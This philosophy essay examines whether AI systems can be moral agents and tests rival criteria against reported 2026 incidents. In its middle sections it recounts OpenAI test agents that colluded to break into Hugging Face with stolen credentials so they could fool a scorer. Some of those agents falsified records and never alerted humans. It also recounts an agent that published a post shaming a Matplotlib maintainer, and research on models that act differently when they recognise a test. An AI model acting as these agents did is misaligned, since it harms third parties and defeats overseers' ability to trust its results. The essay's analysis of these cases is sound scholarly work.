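### Too many agents, or a different subject

Many people will think a criterion is too broad if it makes a spam filter a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders accept that theirs does, and call this a drawback of their view. They suggest that even Menace, a machine made of matchboxes, could qualify if it supplied the moves in a commercial game that failed because Menace kept losing. It is hard to see losing those games as a moral failing on the machine's part.

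Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, examines an earlier statement of the view and argues that ethics requires a grasp of meaning that computers in their present form lack. He distinguishes data from information, which is data with meaning. A computer can store the fact that a gold ring with points sits on a man's head, but knowing that it is a crown, and what follows from that, requires understanding a society's practices. Applying a moral theory to a situation takes the same kind of understanding, because somebody has to pick out the relevant facts from a practically infinite number of others. Stahl thinks that this requires, among other things, a physical existence in the world.

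Stahl makes the point with the Moral Turing Test, which the philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues had proposed in 2000. Under this test, a machine is a moral agent if people who discuss morality with it in writing do no better than chance at telling it from a human being. Stahl expected computers to have trouble passing, because a conversation about right and wrong can draw on anything in human life. Like Descartes's tests, this argument weakens as machines get better at talking, and a critic then has to explain why a fluent machine still doesn't understand.

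Floridi and Sanders can reply that understanding matters for responsibility but not for being a source of good or evil. This answers the charge that their view is false, but it leaves them claiming only that a computer can cause moral good and harm. Stahl accepts that claim, and his question is whether a computer can act morally as a person does.

Brey (2014) suggests calling machines "moral factors", his term for any part of a network of people and things that affects the network's moral outcomes. Floridi and Sanders might object that this puts a learning system in the same class as a speed bump. But the term would not mislead a jury, and it can cover both without implying that they are alike in other ways.

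#### Who gets to see the program?

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. A user sees only what a program does, while its designer also sees the table of instructions that controls it. If the program cannot modify this table, they argue, the designer can see how it differs from a human being. Such a program is therefore not a moral agent in their view, and its designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

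They next consider a program that can modify its whole table and has learning and a kind of intentionality. Even if it meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, they say, its designer keeps a strong moral responsibility for it. Floridi and Sanders could agree, since they claim only that the program is a source of good or evil, and a designer can be blamed for building such a source. The danger is that a company could use their conclusion to declare its program accountable and deflect questions about its own responsibility.

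The designer's view raises a more serious problem, as the spam filter's two entries in the table suggest. Floridi and Sanders think a level that hides the program is appropriate for modern software because ordinary users cannot read the code. If a firm published its filter's code and memory, the appropriate level would presumably change, and the filter would stop being a moral agent even though it behaved exactly as before. Whether something is a moral agent should not depend on whether a firm publishes its code.

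The same reasoning could exclude people. If neuroscientists could one day record the state of every cell in a woman's brain, what looked like a change in her rules might turn out to be a change in her state under fixed laws, as it did for the beads. At that level she would not be adaptable, and so not an agent. Floridi and Sanders can reply that the right level for moral agency must be one at which human beings qualify, since they are the standard case. This reply lets the woman count as an agent, but it gives no reason to judge the filter by its outward behaviour when we can read its whole program.

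In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Lucas (2012) denies that any level of abstraction is natural, and argues that the one at which H and W look alike is too artificial and simple to capture morality. H and W are indistinguishable because Floridi and Sanders have left out whatever would distinguish them, just as a description that gave only weight would not distinguish a person from an object that weighed the same.

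They can answer that every description leaves things out, and that theirs leaves out what nobody can observe. But it also omits much that people can observe, such as whether H could explain the treatment, would defend it to the patient's family, or would stop if a nurse objected. Their criterion could include these things, and so be much stricter, without mentioning experience.

#### Whether Floridi has changed his mind

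Floridi repeated the argument in *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014), which again allows for moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility, and another version appeared in 2021. In April 2026 the Italian magazine TPI interviewed him for its article *Qual è la morale dell'Intelligenza artificiale* ("What is the morality of artificial intelligence"). He said that a dishwasher washes dishes better than he does but doesn't know how to wash. He also said that AI has no values but reflects ours, and that we can delegate calculation but not responsibility.

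None of this contradicts the 2004 view, which never attributed understanding or responsibility to machines, so he probably still holds it. But his emphasis has changed. The 2014 chapter listed it as an advantage that people could stop searching for a responsible individual whenever something evil happened. In 2026 he worried about chains of decisions so long that everybody is slightly responsible but nobody is responsible enough.

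### Powers's middle position

In 2013 the philosopher Thomas Powers proposed a criterion that requires more than Floridi and Sanders do but still doesn't require consciousness. He counts a computer as a genuine moral agent if its decisions are caused by intentional states, which are states that are about something, and its actions can help or harm moral patients. He thought people were arguing about the wrong features of computers. Doing an important job, such as landing an aeroplane, or seeming to have human abilities, such as autonomy, doesn't show whether intentional states cause a computer's decisions.

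He therefore accepts the traditional theory of action, as Johnson does, but not her conclusion that computers can never satisfy it. The dispensing robot gives some reason to agree with him. It stored the wrong weight for the patient, and a state can be wrong about her only if it is about her. That state also caused the fatal dose.

Johnson could answer that a bathroom scale can also be wrong about someone's weight. The scale's reading is about that person only because people use it that way, and the same may be true of the number in the robot's memory. Powers would have to explain what makes a state about something for the machine, and not just for its users. One possible answer is that the robot itself uses the number, working out a dose from it and checking it against other facts, while a scale does nothing with its reading.

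Even if that answer works, the criterion is too broad, because it could include a machine that, like a cash machine, does the right thing but not for a moral reason. Powers identifies something that a moral agent needs and a mere source of harm may lack, but a moral agent also needs states about right and wrong.

### Morality organised from within

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, tries to say when such states would belong to the machine and not merely to its makers. Lu, a philosopher at UNSW Sydney, asks when an AI system would have an ethics of its own, and proposes three capacities that must work together:

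1. Moral reasoning: the system can work out which principles it ought to follow, as well as apply principles that someone has given it.
2. Moral intentionality: it intends to do what is right according to principles it has reached in this way.
3. Moral reflection: it examines its principles critically and revises them when it finds that they conflict.

Lu defines all three criteria by function, so none of them requires feelings. A driverless car lacks moral intentionality if it avoids pedestrians because it was programmed to. A military drone lacks moral reflection if it learned in training to spare medics and reporters because sparing them earned points. In both cases, rules or rewards from outside explain the good behaviour. Lu thinks we should credit a system with its own ethics when a morality organised within it best explains what it does.

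Two game-playing machines illustrate the difference. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, most observers attributed its success to massive calculation and built-in advice from human experts, rather than to insight into chess. AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built for the board game Go, learned partly by playing against itself and found moves that surprised professionals, who then studied and copied them. Many people said it understood Go more deeply than they did. Lu suggests that a machine would deserve similar credit if its moral judgments were new, worked in new cases and taught people something.

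The comparison with AlphaGo shows how a machine could find new means, but not how it could choose its own ends. AlphaGo found new ways to win, but its designers had decided that it should win, and it never considered whether winning was worthwhile. A machine could likewise find new ways to raise a score that its designers had labelled "moral" without having any ethics of its own. Lu's requirement that the machine work out its own principles is meant to exclude this case, but the comparison gives no example of a machine that meets it.

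Lu also draws the line between inside and outside too sharply. A machine could make the principles it got from training its own by questioning them and applying them for itself, as a child can with the principles her parents teach her. Lu's three capacities, none of which the spam filter has, are a good test of whether this has happened, and a much stricter one than interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.

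A critic might object that a philosophical zombie could display all three capacities while feeling nothing. Lu answers that scientists accept the best explanation of what they observe without first ruling out every imaginable imitation. If a system has long behaved in ways that only moral reasoning explains well, the possibility of a perfect mimic is not a good reason to deny that it reasons. This answer supports crediting the system with the capacities, but it cannot show that they are enough for moral agency. Anyone would agree that the zombie has them, and people like Véliz still deny that it is a moral agent.

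Lu accepts this limit and leaves open whether a system with its own ethics would also be a full moral agent and morally responsible. On Lu's account, responsibility depends on autonomy. Such a system might qualify if reflecting on principles and being open to correction are enough for autonomy, but Lu thinks that probably no AI system will qualify if autonomy also requires a sense of acting freely.

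## How present AI systems fare under the criteria

We can give the hospital's imaginary dispensing robot whatever abilities an argument needs, but the AI agents of 2026 are real, and researchers have records of what some of them did. Most run on a large language model, a program that learned to continue text by training on a vast amount of human writing and was then trained further with rewards for some answers and actions. Engineers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that it can run programs or send messages, read the results and choose its next step. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) cites a suggestion that such systems might order tests and adjust doses by themselves, so a machine like the dispensing robot may soon exist.

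Many AI agents also write out their reasoning as they work. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it is often the best evidence of why an agent did something. But an agent may write down one reason and act on another, as people sometimes do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without access to the internet.

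The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

Agents that got stuck found a way to leave one another messages. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used other people's login details, ran their own commands on the company's servers and obtained some private data.

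Most of the agents were looking for a way to cheat. They already knew how to work out the hidden codes without using the required flaw, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automatic scorer would check their method. They hoped to learn at Hugging Face how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so an agent could have passed by handing in its code. Words like "hoped" and "believed" explain this behaviour well, as they do with a chess program, but using them doesn't show that the agents were responsible for it.

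About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining records of about 1,300 agents. Most records were extremely long, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. METR warns that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR's counts of the agents' motives are therefore rough, and the passages it quotes are better evidence.

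### Reason

The agents were good at finding ways to achieve their goals. They divided up the work and tested one another's results. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, they adopted a way of signing messages that made forgery difficult. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with the claim by Formosa and colleagues in 2025 that current AI systems only react and do not adapt to new contexts. The agents also wasted days trying to get round a check that did not exist, but people make similar mistakes.

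A moral agent must also be able to ask whether its means are acceptable. METR found that agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One noted that it had permission to attack only its own target, not Hugging Face. These findings count against Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. However, METR relied on searches of 10 to 30 records, so its finding doesn't show how common such thoughts were.

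Knowing that an act is outside one's task is different from knowing that it is wrong. A decorator who paints the wrong room has gone beyond her instructions, but she hasn't necessarily done anything immoral. Some agents, however, asked whether the attack was ethical, and one wrote that they should not harm real systems without authorisation. At least these agents could classify the act as most people would.

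A more thorough test is to vary a case and see whether the verdict changes when a morally relevant fact changes, but stays the same when only the wording does. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder put moral dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4o, and to 474 people. They worded the questions so that the same choice was "yes" in one version and "no" in another. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both versions, so they gave opposite advice about the same case. The people did not show this bias. The models also favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than the people did. The researchers traced both tendencies to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

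The models in that study are several generations old, so its results are weak evidence of how often a model of late 2026 would make the same mistake. Passing such a test would also prove less than failing it, because a model could give consistent verdicts just by learning which ones people expect.

At Hugging Face, some agents reached the right verdict and then acted against it. If the verdict could have guided them, then by the criterion of reason they did wrong, like a pharmacist who knows she should check a dose and doesn't bother. If the verdict was recorded but had no influence on what they did next, they caused harm without choosing to do wrong.

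### Freedom

The agents had plenty of operating autonomy. Some ran for days, and OpenAI describes their dangerous actions as ones "that no human directed". This doesn't show that they had moral autonomy or could have held back.

A few of the agents did hold back. One concluded that another agent had uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face, and stayed out of the attack. Another had a key that would have let it delete or restart the company's servers, but decided the ethical risk of using it was too great, though it kept using other stolen access. A third found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents to consent to the email. One of them vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent dropped the idea.

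METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking. If a person said this, we would take it as a poor excuse rather than as evidence that she was unable to stop.

Since nearly all the agents ran on the same model, the refusals suggest that the model was able to refuse. But they may also have happened by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and this alone can make two copies act differently in the same situation. To find out, researchers would have to put many copies in the situation, change one relevant fact, and see whether refusals became more common. METR could not do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the attack.

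The origin of the agents' goals presents another difficulty. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and that training rewarded them for it. The research model may therefore have learned to cheat much as Professor Plum learned selfishness from a harsh upbringing, and the same dispute arises over whether this history excuses the cheating.

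The agents also took on goals from one another. When the agent that had written about unauthorised harm paused, another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. METR notes that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have taken such messages for instructions. An agent that abandons its own judgment whenever a stranger posts an order does not govern itself well. Many human recruits also fail to govern themselves well, yet courts have convicted some of them.

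List's standard for freedom is that choice best explains the behaviour. By that standard, the agents probably had enough freedom to do wrong, if they could also think about morality. By the standard of Formosa and colleagues, they had much less than full autonomy, because training had imposed their values. Kant's standard can't be applied, because neither report could reveal a choice made outside time.

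### Consciousness

If a moral agent needs only access consciousness, researchers can look for it inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did so with Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic. They drew on a theory about the brain. People cannot access most of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who cannot observe the circuits that adjust her posture but can describe and revise her plan to go shopping. According to the theory, information becomes accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many separate processes can read.

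To find something similar in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal states that make the model ready to say a particular word, now or later. A language model works in layers, each of which changes the state it receives from the one before. Call the state at some layer *h*. Let *J* be the average effect that a small change in that state has on the model's final state, measured over a thousand texts. Let *W* be the fixed table that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every word it knows. Then

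*scores* = *W* × norm(*J* × *h*),

where "norm" adjusts the size of the result. The words with the highest scores are those that the state disposes the model to say, whether or not it says them. For example, when the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But "thoughts" and "consciousness" scored highly while it did so, and so did "halfway".

States of this kind had five properties that psychologists associate with conscious access. The model could report them, call them up when asked, reason with them and use them for many different purposes, and they made up only a small part of its internal activity. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

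Claude also differs from the brain in that it passes information through its layers in one direction for each word, whereas in the theory signals loop back and forth between the workspace and the rest of the brain. The method captures only ideas that the model can express in a single unit of text. Anthropic was also studying its own product, though the work received some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of questions to the researchers, who were still changing their report partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

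All five properties concern what information does, and a philosophical zombie would have every one of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Hugging Face's article says the result doesn't show whether it does. People who think experience is nothing more than access will treat the result as evidence of experience, while those who think, like Seth, that experience depends on biology will not.

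People can report their experiences, so it would help to know whether models report their own states accurately. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, inserted it into a model during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. Some of its reports therefore depended on its internal activity. Even a model that always succeeded would only have shown that it had access to its states, not that they felt like anything.

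None of these experiments used the model that attacked Hugging Face. If Himma and Véliz are right that moral agency requires experience, we must presume that the agents caused harm but did no wrong. If Levy is right that access is enough, they may have done wrong, since they could state the objection to the attack and use it in deciding what to do.

### Moral feeling

Hume would ask whether the agents felt anything about what they were doing. Gurnee and colleagues found states connected with empathy in Claude while it was still reading a user's message, and states connected with panic in some safety tests. These states may influence a model as feelings influence people, or they may only reflect how people write about feelings.

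The agents at OpenAI often helped one another at some disadvantage to themselves. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. One hesitated, wrote about an "emotional check" and its gut feeling, and then apparently agreed, partly because it had made a commitment. When METR had the motives of 100 attackers classified, they included helping the other agents for 21 attackers and getting information about the scorer for 97.

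The sacrifices were smaller than they sound, because many of the volunteers believed they could no longer pass anyway. Their training in collaboration may also explain why they volunteered. Even if their concern was real, it was narrow. Agents gave up their own chances for other agents but rarely changed course for the sake of the people at Hugging Face, much like the rats that freed strangers only if they belonged to a familiar strain.

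If the agents felt nothing, then on Hume's view they could not see for themselves that the attack was wrong, however well they repeated what people say about such attacks. If they did feel loyalty to one another, they were more like gang members, whose loyalty can be a real moral motive but doesn't excuse the burglaries it leads them to commit.

### Fitness for blame

The agents could understand and act on one another's demands. They respected vetoes at least sometimes, and they apologised to the others when their experiments set off false alarms. They were less responsive to people. Their instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and they put enormous effort into getting around that restriction.

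A search of all the records found no agent that alerted a human or reported the conduct outside the group, though between three and six considered it. Some of those saw no way to do it, and others wrote that it wasn't their task. A night watchman who gave the second reason for not reporting a burglary would deserve blame, but he would also know whom to call.

About 7% of the agents in METR's records successfully falsified small parts of those records. Their reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide anything from people. So although falsifying records would suggest a guilty conscience in a human suspect, in these agents it shows only that they knew a rule would disqualify them.

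It is also unclear what anyone would be blaming. Most of the leading attackers stopped running on 12 July, apparently because something shut them down, so they cannot answer for their acts. The model they ran on still exists, but the agent that refused to take part may well have run on it too. Locke's test doesn't settle this, because the agents did not share one memory but could read one another's messages.

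OpenAI locked the research model away, isolated its agents more strictly and increased monitoring. People take such precautions with dangerous machines, and they fit what Strawson called the objective attitude. Blame went to the company. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in July did not know how important those exchanges were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. This criticism is fair whether or not the agents were moral agents.

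### Functional organisation

The agents easily meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for agency if the observer looks only at their messages and actions. They responded to their surroundings, acted unprompted, and changed their methods as they learned. But an agent of this kind normally changes only the text it is working from, while the underlying model stays fixed. An engineer who could see both the text and the model would find one unchanging rule, just as the observer who looked inside Menace's matchboxes did. If messages and actions are the right level at which to judge the agents, they were accountable for the break-in, but only in Floridi and Sanders's thin sense, which leaves open whether they did wrong in the ordinary sense.

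Ranisch and Salloch describe a more detailed measure, the philosopher Leonard Dung's "agency profile", which rates a system on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. The attackers would score high on the first four. High scores would show that they were agents to a considerable degree, but not that they were moral agents, since a fox could also score fairly well.

Powers requires states that are about something and that cause harmful acts. The agents' belief about the scorer is a better example of such a state than the robot's record of a patient's weight. The belief was false, it explains why hundreds of agents went on working after they had the codes, and without it they would have had little reason to attack. Powers would therefore have good grounds for counting them as moral agents.

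Lu sets a stricter criterion, requiring a system to work out its own principles, act on them and revise them. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. Its conduct improved even when nobody interrupted it, and states connected with words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active inside it. When the researchers suppressed those states, most of the improvement disappeared. So a model's internal representation of a moral consideration can help to cause its behavior, which is not true of a cash machine. But the trainers chose the principles, and the experiment did not test whether the model could question them. Several agents overrode a principle at Hugging Face, but neither METR nor OpenAI reports that any agent revised one, so on Lu's account they had no ethics of their own.

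The attackers might also have formed a group agent, as a company's staff can. They called themselves a "collective", gave one another assignments, and had conventions for pausing work or vetoing a plan. One veto was based on a moral objection. But a group agent needs a settled way of reaching decisions, and theirs often broke down, which made them more like a crowd with some good organisers than like Gulf's board of directors. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to object to a risky plan and took their silence as approval. Others complained that their requests to pause had been ignored.

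### The attack on a Matplotlib volunteer

A smaller case from February 2026 is harder to judge because there is less evidence. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that Shambaugh rejected a minor code improvement from an account that evidently belonged to an AI agent, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post, which 404 Media quotes, accused him of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents were not welcome. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

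The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, he said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. He apologised to Shambaugh.

If he was telling the truth, the post shows some grasp of moral language, since it presents a rejection as an injustice. A person who wrote it would be spiteful, and Watson would call the spite attributable to her. But the agent may have valued nothing and resented no one, and produced the kind of complaint that angry programmers often post online. Meeting the criterion of reason would then require evidence that the agent could have recognised the attack as unfair and stopped, which a single blog post can't provide.

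If the operator was lying, the agent may have been only a tool for writing what he wanted to say. 404 Media points out that a great deal of activity on a social network supposedly for AI agents came from humans posing as agents. At Hugging Face there were over a thousand records of the agents' reasoning, but here the public has mainly the word of an anonymous man with a reason to shift the blame. His own responsibility is clearer. He let a program publish without supervision, and he owed Shambaugh an apology whether or not his account was true.

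### Unknown facts and undecided criteria

More evidence would settle some of these disputes. OpenAI could let researchers rerun the research model in safe isolation, starting copies of it from the moment it joined the attack. The researchers could tell some copies that the servers belonged to a real company and others that the servers were a harmless imitation. If the copies held back much more often when told the company was real, their remarks about ethics would probably have some influence on what they did. The evidence for that influence would be stronger if the difference vanished when researchers suppressed the model's internal states connected with harm.

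Even this experiment could mislead, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues found states connected with words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Claude during safety tests. When they suppressed these states, Claude sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had not shown before. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it treats the situation as a test.

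Even a perfect experiment would not settle other disputes. Véliz and Semler could agree that the copies responded to every relevant fact and felt nothing, and still disagree about whether the copies were moral agents. Pereboom could know exactly which rewards had produced the cheating and would still disagree with Frankfurt's followers about whether those rewards excuse it. If 95 of 100 copies joined the attack and five refused, researchers would know the model's tendencies precisely but still not know whether the copies were one agent or a hundred.

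## Must every list of characteristics leave cases out?

Even if OpenAI published every record of the Hugging Face agents, philosophers would still judge them by different criteria. David Gunkel, who teaches communication at Northern Illinois University, thinks better criteria would not help. In *The Machine Question* (2012), he argues that the fault lies in the method of listing the characteristics of a moral agent and then checking who has them. He gives a shorter version of the argument in *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines* (2013), whose title he takes from Wollstonecraft. She accepted reason as the criterion and argued that women meet it, whereas Gunkel claims that the criteria already fail for human beings, without claiming that any machine meets them.

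### The argument in steps

What he says about moral agents comes to this:

1. Philosophers at first counted only some human beings as moral agents, and admitted the rest slowly.
2. To stop favouring their own species, they made moral agency depend on being a person.
3. They cannot agree on what a person is, so they fall back on consciousness, which appears on most of their lists.
4. They cannot agree on what consciousness is either.
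5. Even if they could, nobody can verify that another being has it.
6. Therefore, nobody can decide by characteristics whether a machine is a moral agent.

Gunkel accepts that the argument applies to more than machines. If we applied the concept strictly, he says, we could not be certain that we ourselves are moral agents.

The conclusion does not follow, because the argument covers only personhood and consciousness. Floridi and Sanders defined interactivity, autonomy and adaptability without mentioning either, and anyone can check a spam filter for all three. Their criterion is too broad, but it is neither vague nor impossible to check. Gunkel therefore has to add that every other criterion fails too, for one reason or another. According to a review on the blog Conscious Entities, he examines several proposals for less demanding criteria in his book and finds them all unsatisfactory. If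 those proposals do fail, that supports his claim about every criterion but does not prove it.

### Excluded from what?

Gunkel describes women, slaves and people of colour as slowly gaining entry to a "gated community of moral agents". The reviewer for Conscious Entities doubts that ancient societies shut women out altogether. Storytellers blamed Eve and Pandora for moral failings and praised Lucretia and Griselda for their virtue, which makes sense only if women can act rightly or wrongly.

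American slavery is a grimmer example of the same thing. In 1855 Celia, an enslaved woman of about nineteen, killed the Missouri farmer who owned her and had raped her for years. The judge would not let the jury consider whether she had a right to resist him, and the state hanged her for murder. Missouri treated Celia as a moral agent by holding her fully responsible for what she did, but it refused to treat her as a full moral patient, giving her almost no protection from what others did to her.

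Some exclusions did concern agency, as when Aristotle wrongly denied that slaves could deliberate. The reviewer says much the same about women and ethnic minorities, arguing that people who came to accept them as equals were recognising facts about human capacities rather than granting a favour.

Gunkel could answer that whoever sets a criterion has power over everyone who must meet it. He quotes the environmental philosopher Thomas Birch, who calls setting any criterion for moral consideration "an act of power over, and ultimately an act of violence". But people who give up criteria still have the power to decide whom to put on trial, and they no longer have to say why. When a criterion is stated, the people it excludes have something to argue with, which is how Wollstonecraft could hold her opponents to theirs.

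### Vague words and ambiguous ones

Gunkel supports his doubts about personhood by quoting Dennett, who wrote that we may one day find the concept of a person "incoherent and obsolete". But Dennett said only that this might happen, and disagreement about a definition proves less than Gunkel suggests. Nobody can say exactly when dusk becomes night, but midnight is clearly night. Likewise, philosophers who define "person" differently still agree that an ordinary pharmacist is a person and that her scales are not.

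Gunkel can fairly reply that clear cases don't help with unclear ones, such as a machine that argues about ethics, so the word "person" may not settle whether some machines qualify. But the dispensing robot isn't unclear merely because other machines are, just as dusk doesn't make it doubtful whether midnight is dark. In the abstract of a talk on machine rights, Gunkel (2013) claims that the concept of a person fails to exclude artificial entities. If he means that the concept is too loose to exclude anything, it should include the weighing scales too.

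Consciousness presents a different problem, because the word may be ambiguous. Gunkel quotes the psychologist Max Velmans, who says it means different things to different people, and the philosopher Güven Güzeldere, who suspects it covers a tangle of separate concepts. If they are right, the solution is to separate its meanings. Philosophers began to do this when they distinguished phenomenal from access consciousness. That distinction let Gurnee and colleagues look for access in a language model without first settling what experience is.

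Gunkel's point about verification is true if verifying means proving, but juries don't demand that kind of proof of a defendant's intentions. In *David J. Gunkel*, a largely admiring review of the book, Coeckelbergh (2012) adds that the problem of other minds comes from Descartes, whose way of thinking Gunkel wanted to escape.

On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the philosopher John Danaher finds that most criticisms of judging by characteristics either describe difficulties nobody can avoid or concern how people have used the method. Uncertainty about other minds seems unavoidable, and Aristotle's remarks about slaves are an example of misuse. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, also grants that our limited knowledge of who has moral status is a real problem, but thinks that dropping the standard conditions for moral status has highly problematic consequences.

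### Being an agent and deserving consideration

Gunkel moves between asking who can act rightly or wrongly and asking who deserves consideration. He argues that nobody can establish agency in advance, then suggests that "moral standing" may be an honour that people confer on others in the course of dealing with them. But a newborn baby has moral standing even though she cannot do wrong. Her parents can give her that standing without treating her as a moral agent who can be blamed for what she does.

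He knows the difference between agency and patiency. In a comment under the Conscious Entities review, he used it to explain why women and slaves mostly had to demand their own rights, whereas animals come to be included morally in another way. He could also say that the tradition he criticises confused the two first, since Kantians hold that agents and patients are the same beings.

His opponents can also confuse the question of what makes something a moral agent with the question of what makes it a moral patient. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), which defends judging by characteristics, emphasises rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness as grounds for moral status. Those qualities suit an agent much better than a patient, because a newborn is a moral patient and has hardly any of them. If we keep the two questions apart, a bad list of characteristics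 for patients is no evidence against a list for agents.

Every definition leaves something out, or it would not define anything. The word "widow", for example, rightly excludes husbands. Gunkel faults one theory after another for its exclusions: animal ethics leaves out plants, and environmental ethics leaves out artefacts. But an exclusion is a fault only if the excluded being should have been included. A critic who wants to show this will normally point to a characteristic of that being, as Wollstonecraft pointed to women's capacity for reason.

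Floridi's theory of information ethics leaves nothing out. He thinks that everything exists as a coherent body of information, and that anything that does deserves at least a little moral respect. Gunkel rejects this theory as well as the lists that exclude, partly because it includes things by ignoring their differences. He objects more fundamentally to anyone setting the terms of membership, so even a list that fitted every case perfectly would not satisfy him.

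### Colin Allen's objections

In his review of Gunkel's book, also titled *The Machine Question*, Colin Allen disputes Gunkel's claim that an agent that isn't also a patient is "unrealistic". Allen points out that a surgeon can be good without ever having had an operation, and a literary agent can be good without being able to write a good book, so Gunkel would have to explain why morality is different.

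Allen is right that the claim needs an argument, but his examples are weak. The surgeon could be operated on tomorrow, and other people can wrong both her and the literary agent, so neither is much like a machine that nothing can hurt. Gunkel could borrow Véliz's idea that nobody understands harm without having felt pain. But Véliz makes sentience a condition of moral agency, so Gunkel would be relying on the kind of criterion he rejects.

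In Allen's view, present machines cannot suffer, but they can do things that matter morally, so engineers must control them. If someone refuses to call the result artificial moral agency, he thinks "nothing really important follows". This is true for an engineer deciding whether to add a check on units, but less true for the family of the woman who bled to death, who may want to know whether anyone wronged her or her death was an accident.

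Allen's most damaging complaint is that Gunkel hardly discusses real machines. He calls Gunkel's "machine" a "will-o'-the-wisp". The book does not mention the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed a control system that he claims would make battlefield robots less likely than soldiers to commit war crimes. It also does not mention Arkin's critic Noel Sharkey, who thinks that robots perceive too crudely to tell combatants from civilians. Arkin and Sharkey disagree about what particular machines can do, and tests could help show who is right.

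Gunkel can answer that he is examining how philosophers ask the question, and that surveying robots would miss the point. This is a legitimate project, but it makes his conclusion hard to apply. Coeckelbergh quotes a passage in which Gunkel says that a philosophy that draws a line between "us" and "them" "inevitably fabricates machines". If a "machine" is by definition whatever a philosophy excludes, no fact about the dispensing robot could help anyone decide whether to include it.

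### What "and" and "or" can do

The charge that lists always leave cases out sounds like a point of logic, so we should see what logic allows. Let *A* and *B* be two characteristics, such as skill at planning and concern for others. Then

{beings with *A* and *B*} ⊆ {beings with *A*} ⊆ {beings with *A* or *B*},

where ⊆ means that everything in the class on its left is also in the class on its right. Adding a condition can only shrink the class or leave it alone. Adding an alternative can only enlarge it or leave it alone.

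Suppose the criterion is skill at planning. It excludes the research volunteer with Alzheimer's disease, who wants to help but can't keep an appointment, and includes the robot that would plan a poisoning as readily as a cure. If we also require concern for others, we exclude the robot, but adding requirements can never include the volunteer. If we instead accept concern as an alternative to planning, we include the volunteer, but the robot still qualifies, and so does any dog that comforts its owner. A philosopher whose criterion wrongly excludes some cases and wrongly includes others must therefore loosen it in one place and tighten it in another, or start again.

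For any finite list of cases, some combination of changes to the criteria will classify every case correctly. Suppose we want to include a pharmacist and a confidence trickster, and exclude a toddler, a sow and a spam filter. The definition "a moral agent is a pharmacist or a confidence trickster" gets all five right. This definition is useless because it explains nothing and excludes other moral agents, such as cooks, but it shows that there is no theorem that every list must fail.

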